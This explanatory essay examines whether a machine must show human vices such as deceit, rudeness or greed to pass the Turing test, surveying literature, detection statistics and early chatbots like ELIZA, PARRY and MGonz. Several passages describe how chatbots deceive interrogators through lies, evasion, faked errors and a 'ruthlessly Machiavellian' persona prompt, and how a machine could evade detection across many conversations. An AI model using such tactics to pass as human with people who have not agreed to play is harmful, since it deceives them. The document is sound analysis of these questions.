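# Whether AI must show unappealing human traits to pass as human in conversation

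## The claim and the test it is about

The Turing test is a text conversation in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950 as a more precise substitute for the question of whether machines can think, and called it the imitation game. Most of the debate since then has been about whether a machine that passes must be intelligent, but a smaller part has been about what character it would need. People are often petty, greedy, devious and moody, and some argue that a machine could pass as human only if it had these traits too, which would make it dangerous to build.

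A milder, related idea appeared in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the 1979 book by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. He predicted that no mere chess program would ever beat everyone at chess. Any program that did so would have general intelligence and be as temperamental as a person, and it might turn down a game because it was bored and would rather talk about poetry. Davis quotes the passage in his *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* and recalls finding it far-fetched even at the time. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which had no temperament, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The argument about character is stronger for the imitation game, because a program can win at chess without resembling a person but has to resemble one to pass as human.

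In its most persuasive form, the argument is that people are petty, greedy, devious and unpredictable often enough that anyone who talks with them for long will notice. A perfect imitation copies every property that an observer could detect. An interrogator who can ask anything could detect these traits by insulting the other party, offering a bribe or setting a trap for a liar, so a perfect imitation of a person must copy them too. A machine that has these traits is more dangerous than one that lacks them, because it combines the motives that people have learned to guard against in one another with a speed and reach that no person has.

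That reasoning bundles together three claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

- Machines that pass as human need unappealing traits, meaning pettiness, greed, deviousness, hostility or erratic behaviour.
- The need follows from the task itself, and not from the habits of particular judges or the weaknesses of particular machines.
- The traits make AI systems more dangerous, or harder to oversee, where oversight means the testing, monitoring and correction of a system by the people responsible for it.

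Any of these could hold without the others. Interrogators might expect people to be rude and vote accordingly, so rudeness would help a machine pass even though the rules don't require it. A machine might need a bad temper to pass, but that temper might not make it more dangerous. An AI system can also be dangerous without any human vice, so proving that polite machines pass would not prove that they are safe.

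### The rules of the test

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Turing Test* describes Turing's game as having three players. An interrogator sits in a separate room from a person and a machine and knows them only as X and Y. The interrogator questions both witnesses ("Will X please tell me whether X plays chess?") and then declares which one is the person. The machine wins if the interrogator gets this wrong. The human witness tries to help the interrogator get it right.

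This is the three-party form. In the two-party form, the interrogator talks to one witness and decides whether it is a human or a machine. Warwick and Shah (2015), in *Passing the Turing Test Does Not Mean the End of Humanity*, trace both forms to Turing. They consider the three-party test harder for machines, most likely because the interrogator can compare two sets of answers side by side. The interrogator has less time for each witness, though, about two and a half minutes, because two witnesses share the five minutes. They also quote a later description by Turing, in which a jury of people who are not experts on machines asks the questions and the machine has to fool "a considerable portion" of them.

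Sources disagree on what counts as passing the Turing test. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes. Warwick and Shah treat this as the pass mark, so a machine passes if interrogators fail to identify it in at least 30 per cent of its games. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the figures as part of a forecast, and the percentage, the time and the number of exchanges as adjustable. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on games and machine learning, sets a stricter standard, requiring the machine's behaviour to be indistinguishable from a human's.

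In a three-party game, the natural measure of that stricter standard is the win rate, the share of games in which the interrogator picks the machine as the human. If interrogators cannot tell the witnesses apart, they are guessing, and the machine wins 50 per cent of the time. A machine that only just meets Turing's figure wins 30 per cent. A win rate far above 50 per cent would mean that interrogators can detect a difference but misidentify which witness is human, so the machine would not be a perfect copy either. The same percentage can mean different things in different experiments because scoring rules vary. A win rate comes from a forced choice, whereas Warwick and Shah let their judges answer "unsure" and counted that answer about a machine as a failure to identify it.

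All this matters because the argument's middle step is about a perfect imitation, and a few minutes with a stranger require much less than that. In Hofstadter's (1981) *A Coffeehouse Conversation on the Turing Test*, a dialogue between three students, one student suggests tests lasting a minute, five minutes, an hour and so on. Bruce Edmonds, whom Ronald and Sipper quote in *Intelligence is not Enough*, wanted a "long-term Turing Test", in which the candidate has to keep up the imitation over a reasonable period, interrupted by dealings with the rest of the world. *The Turing Test (draft)* describes the extreme case of a pen-pal who writes emails for a lifetime without ever giving anyone reason to doubt that a real person is writing them. Someone who corresponds with a friend for forty years will probably see that friend sulk, fib and hold a grudge, while an interrogator with two and a half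 minutes may well see none of this.

The interrogator may also raise any topic, provoke the witness and follow up on the answer. When a student in Hofstadter's dialogue asks whether one can put any question at all, "with no holds barred", another replies that this is the whole idea. The same student would grow suspicious of a machine that kept avoiding emotional subjects. She would doubt that it thinks, but an interrogator who only wants to identify the machine could use the same clue. Wheeler (2010), in *Plastic machines*, attributes the difficulty of the test to the diversity of human behaviour, which he describes as a context-sensitive kind of plasticity. People adapt their behaviour to the situation, so an interrogator who can change the situation can look for a witness that fails to adapt.

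### A strong and a weak reading

The claim that a machine "needs" unappealing traits is ambiguous, as an invented exchange shows. An interrogator chats about a film for two minutes and then types, "You're a bot, and a dull one." One witness retorts, "you've asked me about the same film three times, so who's dull?" Another replies, "lol ok. long day." A third thanks the interrogator for the feedback and offers to make the conversation more engaging.

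On the strong reading, every machine that passes must actually show unappealing traits, so only the witness that hit back could be a machine on its way to passing. On the weak reading, a machine that passes must be able to show such traits when the conversation would draw them from a person. The witness that shrugged could still pass, because plenty of people let one insult go, but it would be in trouble if the interrogator grew steadily nastier and it kept shrugging. The grateful reply looks bad on either reading, though perhaps because it sounds like customer service rather than because it lacks malice.

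A single machine that reliably passes while remaining pleasant is enough to refute the strong reading. The weak reading is much harder to refute, because a pleasant transcript may show only that nobody provoked the machine, so a fair test needs interrogators who do. The weak reading is also far less alarming, since a novelist who can write a convincing blackmail letter has the ability it requires, and nobody considers the novelist a threat for that.

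### Which traits?

"Unappealing traits" covers several largely unrelated things. Lying has the strongest case for being necessary, because the game involves pretending to be human. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a machine that refuses, on moral grounds, to lie or pretend, and notes that the question "Are you a machine?" would quickly expose it. If follow-up questions are allowed, a machine that gives one false answer also tends to need others, such as an invented job, home town and weekend. But this deceit is narrow, and the rules allow it. A witness can keep it up without being devious in the wider sense of manipulating people for gain.

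Hostility appears in text as insults, sarcasm and contempt, so researchers can count it and compare the amounts in human and machine writing. Greed is harder to observe because it concerns what someone wants, and a chat with a stranger offers little to take. In 2001, Ronald and Sipper asked whether a machine that had passed the test and found work as a financial adviser could embezzle money. They distinguished embezzlement from an innocent error, which any doctor may make, and observed that intentional wrongdoing presupposes some motivation. People understand why a bank clerk might steal, but Ronald and Sipper left open what would motivate the machine, which can't be inferred from its conversational skill.

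Unpredictability can mean moodiness, such as warmth in one message and irritation in the next, or it can mean behaviour that the people in charge of a system fail to foresee. The second kind is the one that matters for oversight. A student in Hofstadter's dialogue repeats the idea that weapons will become less predictable as their computers become more sophisticated, until some missiles turn pacifist and fly home. Those missiles are unpredictable in the second sense, because of moral scruples rather than vice.

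Plain fallibility (typing errors, slow arithmetic, gaps in knowledge) is separate from moral failings such as spite. Turing expected a machine to make deliberate mistakes in order to pass, but evidence that errors help a machine pass is not evidence that spite does. Fallibility may even make AI less dangerous. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) proposes deliberate limitations as a way to make AI safer.

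### Language models and their manners

Most of the recent evidence comes from language models, some of which have passed versions of the test. A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every word or fragment of a word that might come next. To write, it selects one of the likely candidates, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of mostly human writing, adjusting the numbers inside the program until it predicts that writing well. The writing includes quarrels and scams as well as recipes and textbooks, and at this stage the model can continue any of them. Developers then train it further, on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own answers, to make the preferred kinds of reply more probable. This stage, called post-training, produces the familiar assistant, which is helpful, courteous, rather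 wordy and slow to take offence.

An assistant of this kind makes a poor witness by default, and its politeness is only one reason. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a set of checks for undesirable behaviour in AI assistants, faults an assistant for inventing a family, a hobby or an anecdote about its weekend, and for not disclosing that it is an AI when a user shows signs of treating it as a real person. A machine has to do much the same things to win the Turing test.

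Experimenters therefore use a persona prompt, which tells the model in writing what character to play and how to write. The prompt becomes part of the text that the model continues, without changing the numbers inside the model. *How Well Can LLMs Echo Us?* (2024) prints one for a Turing test. It describes the model as "ruthlessly Machiavellian", lists manners that make people suspect an AI, and recommends nonchalance. Three of the listed manners are forms of excessive niceness: being too friendly, too compliant and too eager for affirmation. The others, including formality, verbosity, cleverness and ignorance of current events, concern style or knowledge. So although the prompt casts the model as a schemer, it mostly tells the model to come across as casual and a little bored. Other prompts are designed to produce warmth. Those in *AI-Driven Agents with Prompts Designed for High Agreeableness*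 (2024), for example, call for a personality trait that is close to the opposite of hostility.

### Display and disposition

A model that follows a prompt to play a nasty character writes like a nasty person during that conversation. Nastiness that appears in the text is a display, whereas a disposition is a lasting tendency that also shapes behaviour in other settings. An actor who plays Iago every night displays treachery on stage, but this gives his friends no reason to distrust him.

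Hofstadter's students argue over a version of this distinction. One insists that a simulated hurricane isn't wet and doesn't tear the computer apart. Another answers that people recognise a hurricane by its effects and have no hidden essence to check for. The appeal to effects is useful for questions of danger, because it lets researchers test a model's disposition without first deciding whether a machine feels anything. They can remove the prompt, give the model different work, and see whether it still behaves spitefully or deceitfully.

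The claim about danger depends mainly on an AI's dispositions, although displaying a trait can by itself harm a victim of fraud or abuse. The worry about human-like motives is also different from the worry about human vices. *Why We Should Defer the Creation of Autonomous, Human-Level Forms of AI* imagines an android with human-like motivations, but the motive that starts its story is self-improvement, which is neither petty nor greedy. The essay compares it to fitness programmes and advanced education.

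Other writers doubt that the danger comes from human character. According to *The Problem with 'Friendly' Artificial Intelligence* in The New Atlantis, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the risks of AI, traces resentment and the urge to rebel to the tribal politics of human evolution, and calls the idea of a humanlike robot rebellion silly. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book he co-wrote, predicts that an AI would be indifferent to people and kill them as a side effect of pursuing its own ends. Warwick and Shah deny that a machine reaches human-level intelligence by passing the test, let alone that it puts humanity at risk.

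## Whether the claim follows from the rules of the imitation game

Turing did intend the machine to behave imperfectly. The computers of 1950 could already add faster and more accurately than any person, so an interrogator could expose one by setting a long sum and timing the answer. *Turing Test*, a survey of the debate by Saygin, Cicekli and Akman (2000), describes his remedy, in which the machine waits about 30 seconds before answering and sometimes gets the sum wrong. *Normality and the Turing Test* (Kabbach, 2025) quotes Turing's 1950 paper, in which the machine has to "deliberately introduce mistakes in a manner calculated to confuse the interrogator". In a 1952 BBC discussion, Turing allowed the machine "all sorts of tricks", such as waiting a bit before answering and making spelling mistakes.

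In these passages, the machine shows faults of skill, such as miscalculating, hesitating and misspelling, but it doesn't insult the interrogator, ask for money or hold a grudge. Each fault hides something that a computer does too well to pass as human. Turing's critics doubted that machines could acquire some pleasant traits. Saygin and colleagues mention a sense of humour, creativity, falling in love and enjoying strawberries.

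The same logic could apply to manners, though. An inhumanly patient machine would have to hide its patience, just as it has to hide its speed at arithmetic. But it would only have to seem less patient, not cruel. Turing's machine likewise doesn't become bad at arithmetic by faking a few errors, and Saygin and colleagues point out that programmers could remove the faked errors once it had passed the test.

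### Normal behaviour and correct behaviour

Kabbach argues that the mistakes serve a wider aim, which was to model an ordinary mind rather than an exceptional one. He quotes a remark that Turing reportedly made at Bell Laboratories in 1943, that he was after "just a *mediocre* brain". In Kabbach's view, real people fall short of correct behaviour, so a machine that always behaves correctly will stand out. His main example is spelling. He cites a finding that only 10.7 per cent of native English speakers' essays in two large examinations had no spelling mistakes. Random errors would not be enough, because the machine has to make the mistakes that people normally make.

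The same argument could be made about temper instead of spelling. Somebody who never snaps, sulks or slightly distorts the truth is at least as unusual as somebody who never misspells a word, so a machine that aims at normal behaviour would have to do these things too. This is probably the best support the rules can give to the strong reading.

Kabbach's own discussion gives two reasons why it isn't enough: the gap between normal and correct behaviour is wide for some activities and narrow for others, and where the two coincide, a machine trained on what is correct will also appear normal. In a five-minute chat between strangers, courtesy is usually both normal and correct, and a gap appears only with longer acquaintance or some provocation.

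He also stresses that the average person is a mathematical abstraction. Nobody has exactly the average height, and an average temper likewise comes from pooling people who snap constantly with people who hardly ever do. A witness in the imitation game only has to resemble some person the interrogator could plausibly meet, and some of those people are very even-tempered.

The game also changes how the human witnesses behave. Kabbach argues that because they compete to look normal, they act as they think a normal person ought to act in that setting. This could make them more polite than they are at home, or ruder if they believe a flash of temper will convince the interrogator. How much spite people show in everyday life therefore isn't a reliable guide to how much a machine would have to match in the test.

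### Imitating human weakness

Some critics accept that the test demands human weakness and count this against it. *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, a 1995 paper by Hayes and Kenneth Ford, argued that passing the test was not a sensible goal for AI and that Turing's vision had become harmful to the field. One of its complaints, as summarised in *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (Sugawara and Tsugita, 2023), is that the machine has to hide whatever it does better than people, because the interrogator looks for the difference between a human and a machine. In the Loebner competition, an annual contest for chatbots, a winning program sometimes mistyped a word on purpose, then backspaced and corrected it at human typing speed. Kabbach quotes Hayes and Ford's conclusion that a truly human-like program would be "nearly useless".

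This objection is to the test as a research goal, and the weaknesses involved are again failures of competence. Making a program type badly to win a prize wastes the developer's time, but it doesn't give the program a reason to harm anyone.

Sugawara and Tsugita also give the example of Loebner competition judges who took a human for a machine because that person wrote long, informative and well-constructed paragraphs. They connect such cases with the philosopher Diane Proudfoot's reading of Turing, in which the game measures the interrogator's response rather than the machine's performance of any particular task. On that reading, a witness has to match what interrogators believe about people, and any need for rudeness would disappear if those beliefs changed.

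Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, replies that Hayes and Ford misread the 1950 paper as the design for a practical experiment, when Turing meant it as a thought experiment about what digital computers could learn to do. In his view, Turing ruled out machines engineered specifically to pass and meant fallibility to emerge as a by-product of learning from experience. Gonçalves quotes a 1951 lecture in which Turing warned against choosing a machine's experiences so carefully that they forced it into a form decided in advance. Turing called this a gross form of cheating, almost on a par with hiding a man inside the machine.

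The textual evidence supports Gonçalves less clearly than he suggests. In the 1950 passage he mainly relies on, Turing writes that human fallibility is likely to be "omitted" in a natural way when a machine learns. Gonçalves adds words in brackets so that the passage means fallibility is left out of the teaching but the machine picks it up anyway. That may well be what Turing meant, but the same paper mentions deliberate mistakes, and the BBC discussion explicitly allows tricks. Turing seems to have tolerated some pretence in addition to what a machine had learned. Saygin and colleagues suggest that he may have seen such tricks as a final touch on a machine that already handled the more important aspects of human thought.

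Whether a machine learns its faults or its developers add them matters to the argument about vice. A programmer who adds mistakes can include spelling errors and leave out spite. A machine that picks up its faults by learning from people could acquire both together, as language models do from their training text. Gonçalves's account thus describes one way a machine could end up with bad human habits. But the habits would be a side effect of how it learned, and a developer could later train them out without penalty in the game, unless the interrogator can notice that they are missing.

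### Why only the machine has to deceive

Deceit is different because the rules call for it. In Turing's first version of the game, the witnesses are a man and a woman, and both try to convince the interrogator that they are the woman. Saygin and colleagues point out that the man may say anything to cause a wrong identification, whereas the woman has to help the interrogator. Turing then gives the man's part to a machine, so the machine has to mislead the interrogator, while the other witness can tell the truth throughout.

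One could object that this is a poor way to compare a machine with a person, because the machine has to deceive while the person can win by being honest. Saygin and colleagues defend the design as fair. They read Turing as comparing the machine with the man, since neither is a woman and both have to pretend to be one. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often with the machine as with the man, so the machine was measured against a human impostor. In the version most people now run, the human witness doesn't impersonate anyone, so the test no longer includes that comparison.

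A machine in the imitation game has to deceive because it is pretending to be human, and it would have to do so even if no human had ever lied. Suppose the human witness is the most honest person alive. If the interrogator asks "Are you a machine?", this person truthfully says no, and the machine has to give the same answer, which is false in its case. This asymmetry undercuts the argument from human vice, which holds that a machine that copies people must be devious because people are.

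The interrogator has also agreed to play and knows that one of the witnesses is pretending, much as a poker player knows that the others may bluff. Saygin and colleagues object to calling the machine's tricks "cheating" and prefer "deception", because the whole game is about deception. A machine that hides its identity from people who haven't agreed to play does something more serious, but the rules don't require this.

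In *The Meta-Turing Test*, Walsh (2017) regards the reward for deception as a defect and tries to remove it. He lists tricks that programs have used in the Loebner competition, such as changing the subject when a question is hard, posing as non-native speakers so that judges excuse their errors, and acting whimsical so that abrupt changes seem in character. In his version, humans and machines all judge one another. To pass, a machine must consistently convince the humans that it is a person and reliably identify the machines that the humans can identify. Dodging questions is no longer enough, because the machine must also ask useful ones.

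Walsh adds rules that he thinks would also improve the original game. All participants should be college-educated adults or machines imitating them, which would exclude a program that poses as a child. An outside judge could set the topic, or each player could choose it for half of the conversation. He suggests conversations of about 30 minutes, a pool of at least a dozen humans and a dozen machines, and a pass mark of 50 per cent for the three-party game.

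These changes would defeat easy evasions, but a machine in Walsh's test would still have to make people believe that it is human. Walsh describes a different kind of test without this pretence, the Winograd Schema Challenge, which asks what an ambiguous word refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the solver has to work out that "it" means the trophy. If "big" is changed to "small", "it" means the suitcase. The solver doesn't have to pretend to be anyone, so deceit gains it nothing. Deception is therefore necessary in a test of passing as human, but not in every test of intelligence.

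### Silence and evasion

A machine might try to avoid lying by saying nothing. Warwick and Shah give an example of such silence from the tests they ran at the Royal Society in 2014, when a technical fault kept the chatbot Cleverbot from sending any replies. The judge sent six messages over about five minutes, including "silence is golden", and then recorded a verdict of "unsure", which counted in the machine's favour. Warwick and Shah report many other cases in which judges responded similarly. They conclude that a machine could in theory pass by staying silent throughout, which would be equally true of a machine that was switched off.

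Whether staying silent works depends heavily on the scoring rule. In a three-party game with a forced choice, the interrogator can't answer "unsure" and can compare the two witnesses. If one talks like a person, the silent one must be the machine. Warwick and Shah acknowledge this weakness, although they found that judges tended to assess the silent witness on its own transcript alone. Silence can also seem odd from a person who has volunteered to talk. It would keep an honest machine from being identified only where the judges can abstain or fail to compare the witnesses.

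Evasion works better, because people often evade questions. At the same event, a judge asked the chatbot Eugene Goostman how heavy it was. It replied that its grandfather had taught it not to disclose such information, and asked where the judge came from. The judge, an expert on machines and robotics, marked it as human. A machine could respond to "Are you a machine?" with a joke or a question, as many human witnesses would.

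The machine would still be playing dishonestly, since it makes the joke to create a false belief. Evasion also gets riskier with repetition. One human witness at the Royal Society twice answered "I don't know", in slightly different spellings, when the judge asked for a name. The judge took this person for a machine and took the machine in the parallel conversation for a man. An interrogator who keeps pressing the question will eventually force the machine to choose between a flat denial and a suspicious refusal. So the rules always require the machine to deceive, but require an outright lie only when the interrogator insists on an answer.

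### Pettiness, greed and unpredictability

To pass, a machine has to deny being a machine, because nearly all humans would. Nothing comparable forces it to be petty or greedy, since no question gets a petty answer from nearly all humans. A witness who turns down an interrogator's bribe still sounds human, and in most chats between strangers, neither person shows any greed.

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block used a thought experiment to argue that a machine could pass the test without being intelligent. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to everything an interrogator might type at every stage of a conversation lasting up to an hour, then looks up each reply and sends it. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) explains that the replies might be those a fictional Aunt Bertha would have given. Nobody could build the machine, because the table of replies grows exponentially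 with the length of the conversation.

The Aunt Bertha example works equally well against the strong reading, that a machine must show unappealing traits to pass. Suppose Aunt Bertha is a kind and patient woman who would not lose her temper in an hour with a rude stranger. A machine that copies her passes whenever she would, and it never shows any spite. If it needed spite to pass, so would Aunt Bertha, and interrogators would have to judge that she was not human. The machine's only false answer would be its claim to be a person, which would be true if she said it.

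The weak reading, which requires only the ability to show such traits, holds for the imitation of most people but fails for a few unusually placid ones. If Aunt Bertha's patience can run out within the hour, the table contains what she says when it does, so the machine can respond the same way. If it can't, the machine doesn't need the ability. Whether an interrogator would find such a placid person believable depends on how rare such people are, which has to be measured.

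Unpredictability is even easier to produce without vice. Saygin and colleagues recount that Turing set up a program on the Manchester computer and defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its answers to untried values. The program had no moods to make it hard to predict. Language models usually pick the next word partly at random, so they can answer the same question differently each time. This protects a machine from an interrogator who repeats a question to see whether it gives the same answer word for word.

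A human witness also varies within limits, so wild swings would look strange. The contest programs that Walsh describes used whimsy to hide their failure to follow the conversation, but a machine that can follow it doesn't need to do this. Variation within limits need not trouble the people in charge of a system either. They can know how likely each response is without being able to predict the next one, just as a casino knows the odds of a dice throw.

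### What one trait can reveal

How much a machine loses by never showing an unappealing trait depends on how common the trait is among people. Suppose that a share p of people show the trait in a given conversation, the machine never does, and the interrogator in a three-party game knows this and looks at nothing else. If one witness shows the trait, which happens with probability p, the interrogator correctly identifies that witness as the human. Otherwise, the interrogator has to guess and is right half the time. The overall accuracy is p + (1 − p)/2 = (1 + p)/2.

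The two-party test gives the same figure if half of the witnesses are machines. The interrogator says "human" when the witness shows the trait and "machine" otherwise, and is right about all the machines and a share p of the humans.

If, for illustration, one person in ten shows pettiness in a five-minute chat, the interrogator is right 55 per cent of the time and the machine wins 45 per cent of its games. If the interrogator instead delivers an insult that makes, say, 60 per cent of people snap, the machine's win rate drops to 20 per cent. Provocation matters so much because it lets the interrogator choose a situation in which people are likely to show the trait.

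A machine that never snaps would still meet Turing's figure of 30 per cent as long as no more than 40 per cent of people snapped. It would fall short of the stricter standard of 50 per cent if anybody snapped, though a small shortfall is hard to detect. An experimenter would need about 400 games to tell a true win rate of 45 per cent from one of 50 per cent with reasonable confidence, because with fewer games the gap of five percentage points would be less than two standard errors.

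These accuracies are the best that an interrogator could achieve from this trait alone. Real interrogators don't know that the machine never snaps, and some may take a burst of temper for a malfunction and therefore a sign of the machine. They can also use other clues, such as knowledge and style, and so may do far better than 55 per cent.

Repeated provocation within a conversation makes it harder for a machine to pass. If an interrogator had three provocations that each made 60 per cent of people snap, and people's reactions to them were independent, then 94 per cent would snap at least once. A machine that never snapped would lose about 97 per cent of its games. Reactions are unlikely to be independent, because someone who shrugs off the first insult will often shrug off the next, so the true figure would be lower. Still, the weak reading is strongest here, because a determined interrogator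 can make calm rare among people, and a machine that can only stay calm will lose more often as a result.

The calculation also applies to a machine that shows the trait in a share q of conversations. The interrogator's best accuracy is then (1 + d)/2, where d is the absolute difference between p and q. If one person in ten is petty and the machine is petty in every conversation, d is 0.9 and the interrogator is right 95 per cent of the time. If the machine is never petty, the interrogator is right only 55 per cent of the time. So when a trait is uncommon, always showing it is a far worse strategy than never showing it, which is close to the reverse of the strong reading.

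### From one conversation to many

A reader can distinguish people from a machine more accurately by studying many conversations together. Suppose a file contains n transcripts, either from n different people or from n sessions with one machine. The chance that at least one of the people shows the trait is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which replaces p in the formula. The table gives the accuracy of a reader who looks only for the trait and knows that the machine never shows it.

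| Share of people who show the trait in one conversation | 1 conversation | 10 conversations | 50 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.5% | 54.8% | 69.7% |
| 10% | 55% | 82.6% | 99.7% |
| 60% | 80% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A trait that barely helps an interrogator identify a machine in one chat can become almost conclusive over fifty. If the machine is pleasant every time, no single transcript looks wrong, but fifty human strangers in a row would probably not all be pleasant.

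An ordinary Turing test doesn't work like this, even when it includes many games. Shieber quotes Turing as saying in 1952 that each jury would have to judge "quite a number of times" and would sometimes be dealing with a real man, so it couldn't simply answer "machine" every time. But if each verdict rests on one conversation, fifty games produce fifty verdicts, each with a 55 per cent chance of being right. Playing more games gives a more precise estimate of the machine's win rate but doesn't lower it. Only someone who reads the conversations as a set, such as a moderator going through an account's history, can reach the accuracy in the table's last column.

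It also matters that the fifty people are different. If everybody were petty a tenth of the time, independently in each conversation, fifty conversations with one pen-pal would be just as revealing as fifty with different people. But if a tenth of people were petty in every conversation and the rest never were, fifty conversations with one person would reveal no more than one did, and accuracy would stay at 55 per cent. Human character lies somewhere in between, so a machine that plays one mild-mannered person for years is harder to detect than one that plays thousands of supposedly unrelated people, all of them mild-mannered.

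A good record over repeated trials may show little about kinds of conversation the trials left out. Shieber compares testing a machine to throwing darts at random at a board that is partly red. If three-quarters of the darts land on red, probably at least half of the board is red, and the chance of being badly misled falls exponentially with the number of throws. With 100 throws it is about 1 in 500. The inference works because the darts can land anywhere. If interrogators only make small talk, they throw all their darts at one corner, and a thousand friendly transcripts will be little evidence of how the machine responds to an insult.

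An occasional outburst wouldn't be enough for a machine to fool a careful reader of many transcripts. Suppose the machine is petty in 5 per cent of its conversations and people are petty in 10 per cent. A file of fifty conversations from either source will usually contain at least one petty remark, so finding one is weak evidence. But a reader who attributes files with four or more petty conversations to people, and the rest to the machine, will be right about three times in four, and longer files bring the accuracy closer to certainty. A machine can pass in one conversation by being pleasant, since plausible people are often pleasant. To pass in a great many under different names, however many the reader sees, it has to behave badly about as often as people do.

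## What rude, evasive and error-prone chatbots achieved before language models

Computer programs began to fool people in the 1960s, long before any program could follow a conversation. Several of the most successful were rude, evasive or apparently ignorant, which makes them the main historical evidence that a machine needs human faults to pass as human. Most worked by fairly simple rules, so it is possible to see how each fault helped the program pass.

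### ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA in the mid-1960s. The program searches each sentence for keywords and applies a rule attached to the most important one (Weizenbaum, 1966). The rule has a template that cuts the sentence into pieces and a pattern that builds a reply from them. Given "It seems that you hate me", the template finds "you" and "me" and picks out the words between them. The pattern then inserts those words into a stock question to produce "What makes you think I hate you". The program would treat "admire" the same way, because it has no information about what either verb means. If it finds no keyword, it prints a remark that would suit almost any sentence or returns to something the user typed earlier.

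ELIZA was polite, but it relied on the human failing of ignorance. Weizenbaum gave it the role of a psychotherapist because a therapist can pose as knowing almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist has a reason for asking, and so credits the program with knowledge and purpose it lacks.

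The early evidence that ELIZA fooled people is anecdotal. *A Turing Test Passed*, a typescript in the Computer History Museum's archive, recounts how a vice-president of the technology firm Bolt Beranek and Newman came to the computer room and found a note asking people to type their messages into the teletype. He mistook a version of ELIZA for his colleague Daniel Bobrow. The writer Brian Christian (2011), in *Mind vs. Machine*, reports that many early users believed they were talking with a person, and that some asked to be left alone with the program. ELIZA deceived these people while being courteous, though none of them was trying to detect a machine.

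### PARRY

The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues at Stanford built PARRY to simulate a patient with paranoia. Colby and Hilf (1972) describe how it works in *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews...*. The program compares each message with stored patterns and classifies it as malevolent, benevolent or neutral. An insult, or a question about the patient's sex life, counts as humiliation and raises a number labelled "anger". A threat of electric shocks raises another, "fear". Both kinds of message also raise "mistrust", and friendly or neutral messages lower all three. PARRY then picks a prewritten sentence to suit the topic and the three levels, so high anger leads to a counter-attack such as "Do you know what you are doing?". If it recognises nothing in the message, it asks what the interviewer means, carries on with the current topic or starts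 a new one.

Eight psychiatrists each interviewed PARRY and a real paranoid patient by teletype, without knowing that either was a program. Colby and Hilf then sent pairs of transcripts to 100 other psychiatrists and asked which patient was the computer. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right. In case psychiatrists knew too little about computers, Colby and Hilf put the same question to 100 members of a computing society, and 32 of the 67 who replied were right. Both results are close to chance. In the 1972 report, 48 per cent was the computer scientists' score, but a popular version, which History of Information repeats from Wikipedia, attributes it to 33 psychiatrists.

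The result is weaker than it sounds. With so few judges, the psychiatrists' true accuracy could plausibly have been anywhere from about 36 to 66 per cent. The judges only read transcripts, so they couldn't follow up on a strange answer, and the interviewers, who could, had no reason to. Colby and Hilf acknowledged that PARRY would fail if the interviewers were experts in both psychiatry and computing.

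It also helped that PARRY only had to resemble people whose illness can make them suspicious and unresponsive. In *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, Shieber (1994) calls this "PARRY's finesse", meaning the choice of a character whose normal behaviour includes the program's failures. Weizenbaum made the same point with a parody, announcing a model of an autistic patient that never responded and noting that it would run on a typewriter with no computer attached.

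Hostile sentences alone were not enough to make a program resemble a paranoid patient, however. In *Ten Criticisms of PARRY*, Colby (1974) answers the objection that PARRY's success came entirely from its prewritten replies. His group had tested a version that chose from the list of paranoid replies at random. On a scale from 0 to 9, psychiatrists rated its "thought disorder" at 5.94, compared with 3.78 for PARRY and 2.99 for real patients. The random version had the same suspicious and angry lines as PARRY but was much less like a patient because it used them at the wrong moments. Colby also conceded that telling person from machine by teletype was not a stringent test, since people accepted "almost anything" as human.

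### MGonz

In 1987 Mark Humphrys, a student at University College Dublin, wrote a version of ELIZA that replaced the therapist with a foul-mouthed bully. In *How My Program Passed the Turing Test* (2008), Humphrys explains that he wanted it to have an unpredictable and slightly scary mood. If a message began with "OK", the program denied that things were OK. It answered "yes" with "i dont believe it", and sentences beginning "You are" with one of several retorts. It might answer other messages with "ah type something interesting or shut up". It occasionally complimented the user, so it seemed to alternate between friendly and hostile.

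Two years later, Humphrys connected the program, now called MGonz, to his account on BITNET, a network that linked universities, so that it answered his messages while he was away. On 2 May 1989 a stranger at Drake University in Iowa wrote to him and quarrelled with the program for almost an hour and a half. The stranger never concluded that no human was replying, though he complained that it sounded like a robot, asked whether two people shared the account, and guessed that Humphrys had stored his favourite phrases under special keys.

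Part of this was luck. MGonz asked the user when he had last had sex only because his question about the account contained "there", which was on its list of sex words. He took offence and kept returning to the subject, which the program would otherwise have dropped at once. Its lack of memory also helped, because it repeated the question regardless of his answers. He took this for disbelief and eventually changed his story from "yesterday" to "over 24 hours ago".

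On a web page with the same title, Humphrys (1995) attributes MGonz's success mainly to obscenity and aggression, and thinks cleaning up the program would have severely weakened it. In his later chapter, he gives equal weight to surprise. The stranger did not know a program might answer, whereas friends who knew about MGonz had short, dull conversations with it. But several other people who came across it without warning backed off as soon as it insulted them. The famous conversation is therefore the best of an unknown number. The stranger had no human witness to compare with the program and gave no verdict. Humphrys says he originally meant his claim that MGonz had passed the Turing test as a joke.

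### Why an insult needs no memory

Christian attributes MGonz's success to verbal abuse being less complex than other kinds of conversation. He calls a conversation "stateless" if each reply depends only on the message just before it. Arranging a trip isn't stateless, because people have to remember which dates they have ruled out. A quarrel can be, since each insult only has to answer the last one, so a program with no memory can keep up its side indefinitely.

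Hostility also makes a chatbot's replies look deliberate when they don't fit. A person who ignores a question during an argument seems to be refusing to listen, and one who repeats an accusation seems to be pressing it. The chatbot does these things because it can't do anything else.

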